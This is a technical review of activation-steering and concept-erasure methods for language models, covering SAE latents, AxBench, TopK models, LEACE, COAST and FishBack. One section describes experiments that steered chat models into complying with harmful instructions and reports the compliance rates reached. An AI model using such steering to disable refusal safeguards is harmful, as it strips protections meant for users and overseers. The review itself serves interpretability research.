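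*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of unit at the last layer of Gemma-2 2B and of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. The concepts were the classes in five datasets: four parts of speech, seven kinds of named entity, four news topics, six emotions and 14 encyclopedia topics.

The first comparison listed the 80 units with the highest average activation for each concept. For parts of speech, about 38 percent of the listed neurons appeared on all four lists, compared with about 18 percent of the listed latents from the 16,384-latent SAE. Outlier neurons, which have large activations on every text, could account for part of the difference. The main measure avoids this problem because it depends on how much a unit's activation varies between concepts rather than on its size.

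For each unit, they estimated the distribution of activations on each of k concepts, written f₁ to f_k, and the average M of these distributions. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JSD = H(M) − average of H(f₁), …, H(f_k)

where H is entropy, a measure of spread. If the concepts are equally common, the divergence is the number of bits that one activation reveals about which concept is present. The separability score is the square root of the divergence divided by the square root of log₂ k, so it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap.

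For example, suppose a unit has only two activation levels, high and low, and there are two concepts to tell apart. If the unit is high on 90 percent of texts about one concept and 10 percent of texts about the other, each distribution has an entropy of 0.47 bits and their average has an entropy of 1 bit. The divergence is the difference, 0.53 bits, and the score is its square root, 0.73. With 60 and 40 percent, the divergence is 0.03 bits, but taking the square root raises the score to 0.17.

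| Units in Gemma-2 2B, average score | Parts of speech | News | Emotions | Encyclopedia topics | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.343 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.405 | 0.308 |
| 16,384 latents | 0.539 | 0.650 | 0.431 | 0.621 | 0.581 |
| 65,536 latents | 0.600 | 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.680 | 0.621 |

Latents separate the concepts better in every dataset, and the larger SAE does better than the smaller one. But the scoring may overrate latents that are rarely active. A unit scores 1 if all its activations come from one concept, and a latent that was active on only two news articles would meet that condition by chance one time in four. More sparsity doesn't always help. In the 2025 preprint of *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, separability on one set of film reviews fell by 18 percent when the average number of active latents dropped from 116 to 55,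 and sparser SAEs usually made the model worse at the classification task.

### Damping by probability

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues then tried to remove one concept at a time. Their method, Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities (APP), asks how likely it is that a given activation came from the target concept. For an activation x and target concept i, this probability is

π = f_i(x) / (f₁(x) + … + f_k(x))

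and APP replaces x by (1 − π) × x, provided that x lies within 2.5 standard deviations of the unit's mean for the target. Otherwise it leaves x alone.

Suppose a unit has the value 2.3, and the densities at 2.3 are 0.6 for sports news and 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 for the other three topics. Then π is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and the activation falls to 0.58. At a value more typical of business news, the same unit's activation would fall much less. AurA, by contrast, gives each unit one damping factor for all its values, and the range method of Haider and colleagues sets every value inside the range to zero.

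APP is gentle but not sparse, since it acts on every unit in the layer except latents that are rarely active on the concept. A unit that carries no information about four topics has π = 0.25 for each, so it loses a quarter of its activation whenever it is inside the window.

The researchers intervened only on the token from which the model predicts the class. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for Gemma-2 2B and an SAE with 65,536 latents. Full masking zeroes the units with the highest average activation for the concept.

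| Method | Units | News, target topic | News, other topics | Speech, target part | Speech, other parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full masking | Neurons | −28.4 | −18.7 | −71.0 | −59.4 |
| Full masking | Latents | −67.4 | −7.1 | −67.6 | −67.6 |
| AurA | Neurons | −15.1 | −3.9 | −12.8 | −6.5 |
| AurA | Latents | −59.3 | −1.5 | −61.5 | −20.9 |
| APP | Neurons | −35.6 | −0.8 | −27.6 | −5.1 |
| APP | Latents | −62.4 | −2.2 | −58.1 | −27.8 |

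Full masking still worked poorly with better units. For parts of speech it was completely unselective, perhaps because so few latents are active on any token that masking the top-ranked ones removes nearly all the active ones. It also raised perplexity by 1.7 to 5.5, while APP on the same latents raised it by at most 0.34.

The partial methods, AurA and APP, did benefit from using SAE latents instead of neurons. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues measure selectivity as the drop in accuracy on the target concept minus the average drop on the other concepts, and they calculate a similar score from the model's confidence. Across five datasets, four SAEs and both scores, latents were more selective than neurons in all 40 comparisons with AurA and 38 of 40 with APP, but in only 19 of 40 with full masking.

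However, a score that subtracts one drop from the other favors strong interventions. APP on latents removed about twice as much of the target part of speech as APP on neurons, but did more than five times as much damage to the other parts, and the score still rose from 0.22 to 0.30. The AurA results on news are more convincing, because the latents had a much larger effect on the target and did less damage elsewhere.

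The DeepSeek results are also mixed. Latents again gave higher selectivity scores in most cases, but APP raised perplexity by between 1.3 and 7.1 when it acted on latents and by less than 0.3 when it acted on neurons. In Gemma, perplexity rose less with the 65,536 latents than with neurons in four of the five datasets. A less accurate SAE could explain the reversal, but the researchers don't test this. They intervened only at the last layer and report a single run of each experiment, though some repeats gave identical results.

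### AxBench: 500 concepts and a judge

Most people want steering to make a model write about something on request, which is far from removing a news topic from a classifier's final layer. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for this kind of steering. It uses 500 concepts for each of four sites in the residual stream, two layers in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2 2B and two in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2 9B. The concepts came from the labels of SAE latents, so every concept had a latent that was supposed to match it.

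For each concept, a steered model answers ten ordinary instructions. Another language model gives each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for how well it includes the concept, how well it relates to the instruction and how fluent it is. The overall score is their harmonic mean:

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but scores of 2, 2 and 0 give 0, where an ordinary average would give 1.33. A model that only repeats "bridge, bridge, bridge" therefore scores 0, even though it mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths, used five of the instructions to choose the best strength for each concept, and reported results on the other five.

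They compared SAE latents with several methods that learn from 144 labelled examples per concept. One of these, difference of means, is the steering vector from contrastive activation addition with its length fixed at 1. The simplest alternative was prompting the model with instructions written by another language model. The same paper also introduced ReFT-r1, which trains one direction both to detect a concept and to produce it. Averaged over the four sites, prompting scored 0.894, ReFT-r1 0.543, difference of means 0.239 and SAE latents 0.165.

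The gap between latents and difference of means is smaller when the two are compared concept by concept. Difference of means won 59 percent of these direct comparisons, with ties counted as half a win. Both methods did far worse than prompting, and raising the steering strength always made the answers less relevant to the instructions.

Choosing latents with labelled data did not improve steering. The latent with the highest AUROC on the 144 examples detected its concept far better on new text than the latent whose label matched (average AUROC 0.917 versus 0.695), but it steered slightly worse, scoring 0.157. This matters for methods that choose neurons by AUROC, because it shows that a learned unit can detect a concept well and still steer poorly.

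Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAEs' poor performance to their automatically generated labels, which tend to describe particular words instead of broader ideas. A latent with the wrong label would fail the benchmark even if it steered some other concept perfectly. The result also provides little evidence about sparsity in neurons, because SAE latents, difference of means and ReFT-r1 all steer by adding a dense vector and differ in how they find its direction.

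### Choosing latents by what they do to the output

Arad and colleagues reply that AxBench used the wrong latents. They distinguish latents that mainly respond to patterns in the input from latents that mainly influence the next token, and measure each role separately.

Both measures start from a list of 20 tokens for each latent. To get the list, they multiply the latent's decoder direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final vector into token scores, and keep the tokens with the highest results. The input score is the share of the tokens that activate the latent most strongly which also appear on this list. For the output score, they raise the latent sharply while the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," and look at the most likely token on the list. If that token has rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens and probability p, its value is

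(1 − r/V) × p

The output score is this value with the latent raised, minus the value with the latent unchanged. Computing it takes little more than one run of the model and requires no labelled examples.

One latent in layer 8 of the model responds to the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. Amplifying it strongly makes the model write "school school school", as if "primary" had been the previous word. A latent in layer 22 has an input score of 0, an output score of 0.81 and a list full of forms of "hair". At a suitable strength, it makes the model write a sensible sentence about a girl's messy hair. In a random sample of 100 latents from each layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B, high input scores were common in the early layers and high output scores in the late ones. Few latents had both, and those that did often produced words associated with the intended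 one rather than the word itself, such as "lenses" for a latent about "contact".

Arad and colleagues reran AxBench on Gemma-2 9B, and the average rose considerably when they kept only the latents with an output score of at least 0.1. The next table shows their results beside those Wu and colleagues reported.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
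| Difference of means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE latents, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latents, rerun without filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE latents, rerun with filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Filtering raised the score by 86 percent at layer 20 and by 21 percent at layer 31, compared with Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered rerun. They describe the improvement as two to three times, but that compares their filtered result with the old figures, and much of the difference appeared before filtering. At layer 31, rerunning the experiment without filtering raised the score from 0.140 to 0.387, which they suggest could be due to different instructions or an unstable judge.

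The filtered averages also leave out every concept whose latent failed the filter, while the scores for the other methods cover all the concepts. Latents with high output scores promote a few specific words, and concepts of that kind may be easier for any method to steer. A fair comparison would score difference of means and ReFT-r1 on the same subset. The experiment shows that some latents steer well and that a test that takes little compute can find them in advance, but it doesn't show that an SAE has an effective latent for any given concept.

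One latent may not be enough to steer a concept. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several steering methods and tasks, choosing the latents with the highest statistical scores is not the best way to steer. It also discusses feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one concept among several similar latents. Latents whose directions resembled that of a classifier trained to detect the behaviour had similar steering effects, so adding such neighbours could improve the selection. If so, a concept can be spread over several units even in an SAE trained to give each concept its own unit.

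### Training a language model with sparse neurons

When an SAE has no latent for a concept, it is unclear whether the SAE missed the concept or the model never represented it separately. SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points also learn different latents. In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) avoid both problems by building the sparsity into the language model.

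The units in their model are the coordinates of the hidden vector that passes from layer to layer. At the end of every layer except the last two, the model keeps the 64 largest numbers in this vector and sets the rest to zero. With a limit of two instead of 64, the vector (0.2, 1.5, −0.3, 0.9) would become (0, 1.5, 0, 0.9). Training phases in the limit over its first fifth. Unlike the axes of an ordinary residual stream, these axes are privileged by design, because rotating them would change which numbers are largest.

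The restriction made the neurons more selective. Takahashi and colleagues found that neurons' activations were spread less evenly over the vocabulary than in ordinary models at nearly every depth. Coordinate 894 came to respond to the word "work" in almost all layers, so researchers could follow a single neuron through the model and its training.

Steering adds a constant between 5 and 30 to one neuron at every token, before the model picks the 64 largest activations. This is about as sparse as an intervention can be, although lifting a neuron into the top 64 also pushes another one out. Given the prompt "Once upon a time," the unsteered model began a story about two brothers. Raising the "work" neuron produced text about a power plant with a huge engine, and raising a "science" neuron produced text about a young man who visits some scientists. Raising a "number" neuron produced a string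 of number words that formed no sentence.

Takahashi and colleagues print one text for each of four neurons and give no steering scores, so it's unclear how often the method works or how it compares with a dense vector in the same model. They also chose neurons that already looked selective and labelled them by hand. These examples show that single neurons can steer such a model, but not that most concepts have such a neuron.

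The models are small, with 8 to 24 layers, vectors of 1,024 or 2,048 numbers and about 20 billion tokens of training text. These are the results for the largest pair, with 24 layers and 2,048 numbers:

| Measure | Ordinary model | TopK model |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, held-out training text | 9.33 | 11.63 |
| Perplexity, Wikipedia | 11.73 | 21.98 |
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 64.06% | 32.62% |
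| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 37.49% | 27.90% |
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 25.40% | 27.80% |

Takahashi and colleagues conclude that the restriction "does not materially degrade language-model performance", but their own figures contradict this. Accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 64 percent to not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing, and accuracy on HellaSwag also fell close to 25 percent. An ordinary model of the same width with only eight layers had a perplexity of 11.22 on the held-out text, better than that of the 24-layer TopK model. An experimenter who wants to steer without harming other abilities would start with a model that had already lost much of them.

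### Reserving a place for one concept

Steering may not require making every neuron sparse. In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) fix the location of a few chosen concepts during training and leave the others unconstrained. They argue that only a small share of a large model's concepts matter for safety, so anchoring those few need not interfere with the rest.

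They tested the idea on an autoencoder for colours. It compresses the red, green and blue values of a colour into a vector z of four or five numbers, scaled to length 1, and then reconstructs the colour. The training loss has three parts:

loss = reconstruction error + separation + anchoring

The separation term is the average, over pairs of colours in a batch, of their dot product raised to the power of 100. This spreads the colours out by penalising only near-duplicates: a dot product of 0.99 contributes 0.37, while 0.9 contributes about 0.00003. The anchoring term applies only to examples with the label "red" and equals

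1 − z · v

where v = (1, 0, 0, 0), so it pulls red towards the first axis. About 83 of the 96,064 training examples had this label, or 0.09 percent, and the labels were deliberately noisy.

Because the researchers knew where red was, they could intervene without searching for it. Subtracting the component of z along v raised the reconstruction error for red from 0 to 0.28. If red came out as middle grey, the expected error would be 0.25. The error stayed at 0.00 for lime, cyan, purple and the greys. For colours close to red, such as orange, it rose in proportion to their similarity to red.

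Removing red permanently was harder. When Fraser and Wielopolski zeroed all the weights that write to or read from the first coordinate, the error rose by 0.33 for red and by 0.34 for cyan. Anchoring had tied red to that coordinate, but nothing had stopped the model from using it for cyan too. They then trained a version with five coordinates and extra terms that pushed all colours away from the first coordinate, strongly at the start of training and more weakly later, when the anchor drew red back in. Deleting the first coordinate from this model raised the error for red by 0.34 and left the other six test colours unchanged.

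The error on cyan in the first model is a small, fully visible example of the problem with polysemantic units. The experimenters had put red in that coordinate themselves, but deleting it also damaged the model's handling of cyan.

These results also come from the best of 60 models trained for each experiment. From the models with the best trade-offs, the researchers chose the one with the most selective intervention. On a measure of selectivity where 1 is perfect, subtracting the red direction averaged 0.95 over all runs, while deleting the coordinate averaged 0.86 and varied much more. Training also took longer. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, the researchers' summary, acknowledges that 96,064 samples is a lot for such a simple model.

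Fraser and Wielopolski have not yet tried the method on a transformer, where a concept might bypass the coordinates reserved for it through the residual stream, or return through attention from earlier tokens that mention it. Labels would also be less clear-cut than for colours, and the method might need more of them. A residual stream with 4,096 coordinates could reserve one for each of a few dozen chosen concepts with little loss, but not for every concept a language model represents, if these do outnumber its neurons.

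## The view that the smallest change is not the fewest neurons

Some researchers agree that steering should change as little as possible but object to measuring the change by counting neurons. They measure it as a distance, so they consider shifting one neuron by 10 a bigger change than shifting 100 neurons by 0.1 each. They look for the intervention that achieves the intended effect with the shortest distance, and it usually changes every neuron.

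### Three measures of size

The first measure is the number of neurons changed. The second is the length of the shift, which is 10 for the single neuron above and only 1 for the hundred. The two measures often favour different interventions. Suppose a flat boundary separates activations that produce a behaviour from activations that don't. *Genesis Steering* (2026) includes a proof that the shortest path to such a boundary is perpendicular to it. Unless the boundary happens to line up with the neurons' axes, this path changes many neurons. Moving one neuron alone can also reach the boundary, but over a longer distance. (The sparse group lasso in LinEAS is a compromise between these two measures.)

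Length treats every direction alike, although activations vary far more in some directions than in others. The third measure, Mahalanobis distance, corrects for this. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, use it to measure how far an activation vector x is from a set of activations with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ:

√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

The covariance matrix records how much each neuron varies and how strongly each pair of neurons varies together. Because the formula uses its inverse, a deviation increases the distance more in directions where activations normally vary little. With a single neuron, the distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean. The same formula measures a shift instead of a position if the shift replaces x − μ.

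### Two neurons that normally rise together

Suppose two neurons each have a variance of 1, the correlation between them is 0.9, and an intervention must raise their sum by 1. It can raise one neuron by 1 or both by 0.5.

| Shift | Neurons changed | Length | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1.00 | 5.26 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 0.71 | 0.26 |

Both shifts raise the sum of the two neurons by 1. The sum has a standard deviation of 1.95, so this is an ordinary change of about half a standard deviation, and it adds 0.26 to each shift's squared distance. The difference between the neurons has a standard deviation of only 0.45, because they normally rise and fall together. Changing one neuron alone also moves this difference by 1, or 2.24 standard deviations, which adds the other 5.00 to that shift's squared distance.

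If the activations are normally distributed and the model starts from the average, the one-neuron shift takes it to a more abnormal state than the split shift does. About 88 percent of the model's ordinary activations lie further from the average than the split shift takes it, but only 7 percent lie further out than the one-neuron shift takes it. Doubling both shifts lowers these figures to 59 percent and about 1 in 37,000.

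The size of the gap depends on what the intervention has to raise. If it had to raise the difference between the neurons instead of their sum, splitting the change as (0.5, −0.5) would score 5.00, only slightly less than the 5.26 for changing one neuron alone. It is also an assumption that abnormal activations do damage. Later layers were trained on ordinary activations and may react unpredictably to unusual ones, but they may equally not respond to changes in directions where activations rarely vary.

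Vogels and colleagues use the distance to decide how strongly to steer. They compress the activations to fewer dimensions, find the distance within which 95 percent of the examples of the target behaviour lie, and choose the largest α that keeps the steered activation within it. If no α does, they take the one that comes closest. Their method had the best average steering score in five of six models. However, they compared it with contrastive activation addition at only two fixed strengths, so tuning that baseline for each task might have narrowed the gap. They also steer along the usual difference of means, so their experiments don't test which neurons to change.

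### LEACE, a provably smallest edit

*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, erases a concept from a model's activations with an edit proven to be the smallest possible. After the edit, no linear classifier can predict the concept better than one that ignores the activations and always gives the same answer. The paper proves that this happens exactly when all classes have the same mean activation.

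When the concept is simply present or absent, the edit replaces x by

x − v × (vᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)) / (vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

where v is the difference between the two class means, the same vector that contrastive activation addition uses for steering. The fraction is a number that says how far to move this particular activation along v.

Suppose the first of the two correlated neurons has a mean that differs by 0.5 between toxic and harmless text, while the second has the same mean on both. Fixing the first neuron at its overall mean erases toxicity, with an average squared change of 1. LEACE instead sets the first neuron to the value predicted from the second, which is the first neuron's mean plus 0.9 times the second's deviation from its own mean. Both edits change only the first neuron and make the class means equal, but the average squared change under LEACE is only 0.19.

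Of all the edits that erase a concept by multiplying the activations by a matrix and adding a constant, LEACE makes the smallest average squared change. This is true whether the change is measured by Euclidean length, Mahalanobis distance or any other norm that comes from an inner product. The result doesn't cover the number of neurons changed, which is not such a norm. LEACE changes every neuron whose mean differs between the classes, which in practice is nearly all of them.

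An experiment that erased part-of-speech information from language models gives some idea of how much a smaller edit helps. Researchers compared LEACE with SAL, an earlier method that can achieve the same erasure but doesn't adjust for correlations between neurons. They applied each method at every layer, then measured how many bits the model needed to encode each byte of text (lower is better).

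| Model | No edit | Random directions erased | LEACE | SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 |

LEACE did less damage than SAL in all seven models tested. Some of the remaining loss is unavoidable, since a model that cannot distinguish nouns from verbs will predict text badly. On a narrower task, erasing gender from BERT's representations of short biographies lowered a classifier's accuracy at naming the person's profession only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent.

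The guarantee is narrower than it may seem. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be informative by AUROC when the means are equal. Suppose a neuron has activations of −1, −1 and 2 on three toxic sentences and 0 on three harmless ones. The means are equal, but the AUROC is 0.33, so a method that ranks neurons by AUROC would still find a signal. Erasure is also a different task from steering, which usually has to produce a concept or push it to a chosen level.

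### COAST

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, look for the least harmful edit that reaches a chosen level. Their method, COAST, scales an activation vector to length 1 and calls the result h. It then looks for the replacement x that minimises

(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

under two constraints. The new vector must also have length 1, and its alignment with the target direction d, the dot product dᵀx, must equal a chosen value α. Afterwards COAST rescales x to the original length of the activation.

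The objective treats every other concept as a direction f, so steering changes the amount of that concept by fᵀ(x − h). Averaging the square of this change over all the other concepts gives the expression above, with Σ as the average of ffᵀ. Nobody has a full list of a model's concepts, so Nguyen and colleagues instead set Σ to the second-moment matrix of the activations, which is the average of hhᵀ over 100,000 tokens of web text. If activations are sums of concept directions, this matrix gives the most weight to concepts that are frequent or strong, and it also reflects which concepts occur together.

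The vectors that satisfy both constraints form a sphere, like a circle of latitude on a globe. COAST starts at the point on this sphere closest to h, where an older method, Slerp (spherical linear interpolation), stops. It then moves along the sphere in the direction that lowers the objective fastest. Nguyen and colleagues prove that continuously following this path leads to the best point. In their experiments they take a single step, which is fast but only approximates the optimum.

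Suppose h is (0, 0.6, 0.8), the target direction is the first axis and α is 0.6. Slerp gives (0.6, 0.48, 0.64), which shrinks the second and third neurons by a fifth each. If Σ gives the first two neurons a weight of 1 and the third a weight of 0.1, with no correlations, the optimum is about (0.6, 0.57, 0.56). Compared with slerp, this changes the second neuron less and the third more, but all three neurons still change.

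COAST's metric is not Mahalanobis distance. It multiplies by Σ where Mahalanobis distance multiplies by the inverse, and it doesn't subtract the mean first. For the two correlated neurons, assuming their means are zero, COAST's objective is 1 for the one-neuron shift and 0.95 for the split, so the large gap between them almost disappears. The metrics can even recommend opposite changes. Suppose that the first neuron must rise by 1 and the second is free to move, leaving out the constraint on length:

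| Shift | Neurons changed | Length | Squared Mahalanobis distance | COAST's objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1.00 | 5.26 | 1.00 |
| (1, 0.9) | 2 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 3.43 |
| (1, −0.9) | 2 | 1.35 | 18.05 | 0.19 |

Mahalanobis distance favours moving the second neuron in the same direction as the first, because the two normally move together. COAST's objective favours moving it in the opposite direction, which leaves their shared variation almost unchanged, on the assumption that the model uses that variation for many other concepts. The shortest edit leaves the second neuron alone, so here it is also the sparse edit.

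Nguyen and colleagues also identify cases in which length is the right measure. If the other concepts are perpendicular or nearly perpendicular to d, and nothing else is known about them, the point that Slerp finds is the safest choice against the worst case. Weighting by Σ can help only if Σ contains accurate information about where the other concepts are.

### How much the weighting helped

The experiments steered four chat models towards complying with harmful instructions, and tested the steered models on samples of 100 questions from each of six ordinary benchmarks. Plain vector addition reached a compliance rate of 30 to 40 percent in Gemma-2 9B at a cost of 10 to 20 percent in accuracy. COAST did much better, with accuracy up to 20 percent higher than vector addition at the same compliance rate. But COAST differs from vector addition in several ways, including that it preserves the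 length of the activation. The comparison with Slerp isolates the effect of the weighting. These are averages over all steering strengths:

| Model | Compliance, Slerp | Compliance, COAST | Accuracy, Slerp | Accuracy, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 51.67% | 52.13% | 65.95% | 65.70% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 52.68% | 54.76% | 60.10% | 60.43% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.64% | 6.93% | 71.41% | 71.39% |
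| Gemma-2 9B | 19.28% | 19.48% | 71.88% | 72.17% |

The weighting made almost no difference, so most of COAST's advantage over vector addition must come from what it shares with Slerp. Both methods keep each activation's length fixed. They also scale the target α by how strongly the activation already aligns with d, so they barely affect tokens unrelated to harmful requests. Taking more than one step towards the optimum might reveal a larger benefit from the weighting, but Nguyen and colleagues found one step sufficient and used it throughout.

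They also report that COAST's objective predicts damage. On Qwen2.5 14B, its correlation with benchmark accuracy was below −0.9 on all six benchmarks. But the data points come from vector addition and COAST at different strengths, and stronger steering raises any measure of size while lowering accuracy. They don't report how well plain length would have predicted the same results.

### Measuring the effect on predictions

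Whether the second neuron should move with the first or against it depends on what the later layers do with it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, therefore measure a shift by how far it moves the model's next-token probabilities. For a small shift δ, the movement is approximately

½ δᵀ G δ

where G combines how the last layer's vector responds to a change at the steered layer with how the token probabilities respond to that vector. If q is the direction in which the concept's score rises fastest, the best shift is proportional to G⁻¹q. With length as the measure, it would be proportional to q itself.

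They tested this on three changes of verb form, such as "run" to "runs", and adjusted the methods until they all made the new form equally likely. They then measured how much the probabilities of unrelated tokens had changed. When they kept the method but replaced G with ordinary length, this side effect grew by a median factor of 1.30 in GPT-2 Small, 1.79 in Llama-3 8B and 2.45 in Qwen3-8B. This is better evidence than the COAST experiments that the choice of distance matters, because the intended effect is equal and only the distance differs. But the test covers only verb endings and the next token, and the figures for the two larger models come from early and middle layers. The calculation also takes a few hundred partial runs of an 8-billion-parameter model for each case, whereas COAST slows generation by 1 to 4 percent.

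Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, provide further evidence that a steering vector's length is a poor guide to its effect. They found the directions in which the effect of small changes to the vector varies most sharply, and removed the vector's component along them. This typically shortened the vector by less than 3 percent but reduced its curvature, which measures how sharply the effect varies, by a median factor of four. Steering along the removed directions alone reversed the intended behaviour in 53 to 100 percent of cases.

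Neither COAST nor FishBack was compared with a method that selects individual neurons, such as AUSteer. The experiments show that some dense shifts do less harm than others, but a sparse shift might do less harm than the best of them.

### When one dense direction is enough

A dense intervention can also be simple in the sense that it has few settings. Adding a multiple of one vector at one layer changes thousands of neurons but requires choosing only the layer and the strength. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies when this is enough. "Rank-1" means that the intervention uses a single direction, and "cheap" means that a good layer and strength can be found in few trials. An intervention found in few trials can still have side effects.

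For each of 20 concepts, such as apathy or a habit of describing everything in terms of cooking, the researchers collected 500 difference vectors from five pairs of contrasting prompts and 100 questions. At each layer, they calculated how similar these vectors were to each other at the last token of the prompt. Steering was more likely to work well at layers where the similarity was high. In three models, searching only the 15 layers with the highest similarity reduced the average number of trials needed to reach 95 percent of the best score found within 50 trials, from 13.7 to 8.2. The best score hardly changed on average, but the restriction noticeably hurt results for 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept.

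Some concepts remained hard to steer because their direction changed from one question to the next. Robertson and colleagues measure this with a ratio they call granularity:

granularity = average similarity within a question / average similarity over all pairs

If the difference vectors have an average similarity of 0.8 both within a question and overall, granularity is 1, and a single direction fits every question. If the similarity within a question is still 0.8 but the overall similarity is only 0.4, granularity is 2, and the averaged vector fits no question well. Granularity had a correlation of −0.46 with the best steering score and about 0.4 with the number of trials. One dense direction is therefore most likely to be enough when a concept has the same direction in every context, but these correlations leave most of the variation between concepts unexplained.

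### Whether fewer neurons are easier to audit

Supporters of sparse steering can reply that changing fewer neurons also makes an intervention easier to inspect. If an intervention changes 100 coordinates, an auditor can look at the text that activates each one, undo the changes one at a time, and see what each contributes. With a dense shift of 4,096 coordinates, undoing one change would usually make no visible difference. An organisation that has to explain why its model behaves differently might accept a somewhat larger disturbance if it can inspect the intervention this way.

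This argument is reasonable if the neurons have readable meanings, but a polysemantic neuron may look harmless in the examples an auditor checks. An auditor can also inspect a dense shift as a whole. Robertson and colleagues call a single direction interpretable because it links the intervention directly to one concept. An auditor can also compute token lists for any direction, as Arad and colleagues do for SAE latents. With LEACE, an auditor can verify that the class means are equal without knowing what any neuron does.

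## Do the selected neurons encode the concept?

Researchers who select neurons for steering often describe them as the neurons that encode the concept. That description combines four claims, and each needs its own experiment:

- Detection: the neurons respond to the concept. The test is to record their activations on new text and see how well they separate text with the concept from text without it.
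- Sufficiency: changing the neurons is enough to produce the concept. The test is to change only them, on prompts unrelated to the concept, and see whether it appears.
- Necessity: removing the neurons abolishes the concept. The test is to silence them on prompts where the model would normally express the concept, and see how much of it survives.
- Exclusivity: the neurons serve nothing else. The test is to change them and measure the model's behaviour on a wide range of unrelated tasks.

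A made-up model with four neurons shows how the first three claims come apart. Its input either contains the concept (c = 1) or doesn't (c = 0). Neurons 1, 2 and 4 always equal c, and neuron 3 is always 0. The model's tendency to write about the concept is

output = max(neuron 1, neuron 2) + neuron 3

| Selected neurons | Do they detect the concept? | Does setting them to 1 produce it? | Does setting them to 0 remove it? |
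|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1 and 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Neurons 1, 2 and 4 tie when ranked by AUROC, although neuron 4 has no effect on the output. Whether neurons 1 and 2 serve only this concept depends on parts of the model outside this formula, since they might also help with spelling.

Most of the evidence for concept neurons concerns detection and sufficiency. For example, Radford and colleagues showed both for their sentiment neuron but didn't silence it. Comparisons with random neurons, such as AUSteer's, show that the selected neurons have more influence than most. That is a weaker claim than any of the last three.

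### Neurons that detect and neurons that the model uses

Early work on detection relied on probes, which are classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activations. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) used probes to look for parts of speech, and found interjections in a few neurons but verbs spread over many. A probe can use information that the model doesn't use. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) therefore compared the neurons best for detection with those best for changing the output.

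They studied grammatical attributes such as tense, number and gender in two multilingual models related to BERT. They defined a neuron as one of the 768 coordinates of a word's vector at the end of a layer, and ranked the neurons in three ways. "Linear" uses the weights of a linear probe. "Gaussian" selects neurons one at a time, each time adding the one that most improves a probe that assumes normally distributed activations. "Probeless" trains no probe and sorts the neurons by how much their mean activation differs between, for example, masculine and feminine words.

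When only a few neurons were used to detect the attribute, the Gaussian ranking did best of the three, even when a linear probe made the predictions. Probeless usually did worst. To test sufficiency, Antverg and Belinkov then shifted the top-ranked neurons towards a different value of the attribute and let the remaining layers predict the word. They counted a success when the model produced the same word in a different form, such as "made" for "makes". They moved each neuron by a multiple of its difference in means, from 8 for the top-ranked neuron down to 0 for the lowest.

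The next table shows the success rate in multilingual BERT at the point where changing more neurons stopped helping, and how many neurons had been changed by then.

| Attribute, changed at layer 2 | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 39%, 60 neurons | 26%, 150 neurons | 38%, 30 neurons |
| Spanish number | 28%, 110 neurons | 19%, 100 neurons | 35%, 60 neurons |
| Spanish gender | 29%, 50 neurons | 25%, 80 neurons | 37%, 50 neurons |

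The Gaussian ranking was the best for detection but the worst for changing the output. This is partly due to the design. Probeless selects the neurons with the largest difference in means, and the intervention shifts each neuron in proportion to that difference, so Probeless makes larger changes than the other rankings with the same number of neurons. Linear's lead over Gaussian is better evidence of a mismatch between detection and changing the output, but Linear tends to share more neurons with Probeless than Gaussian does, so it may have some of the same advantage.

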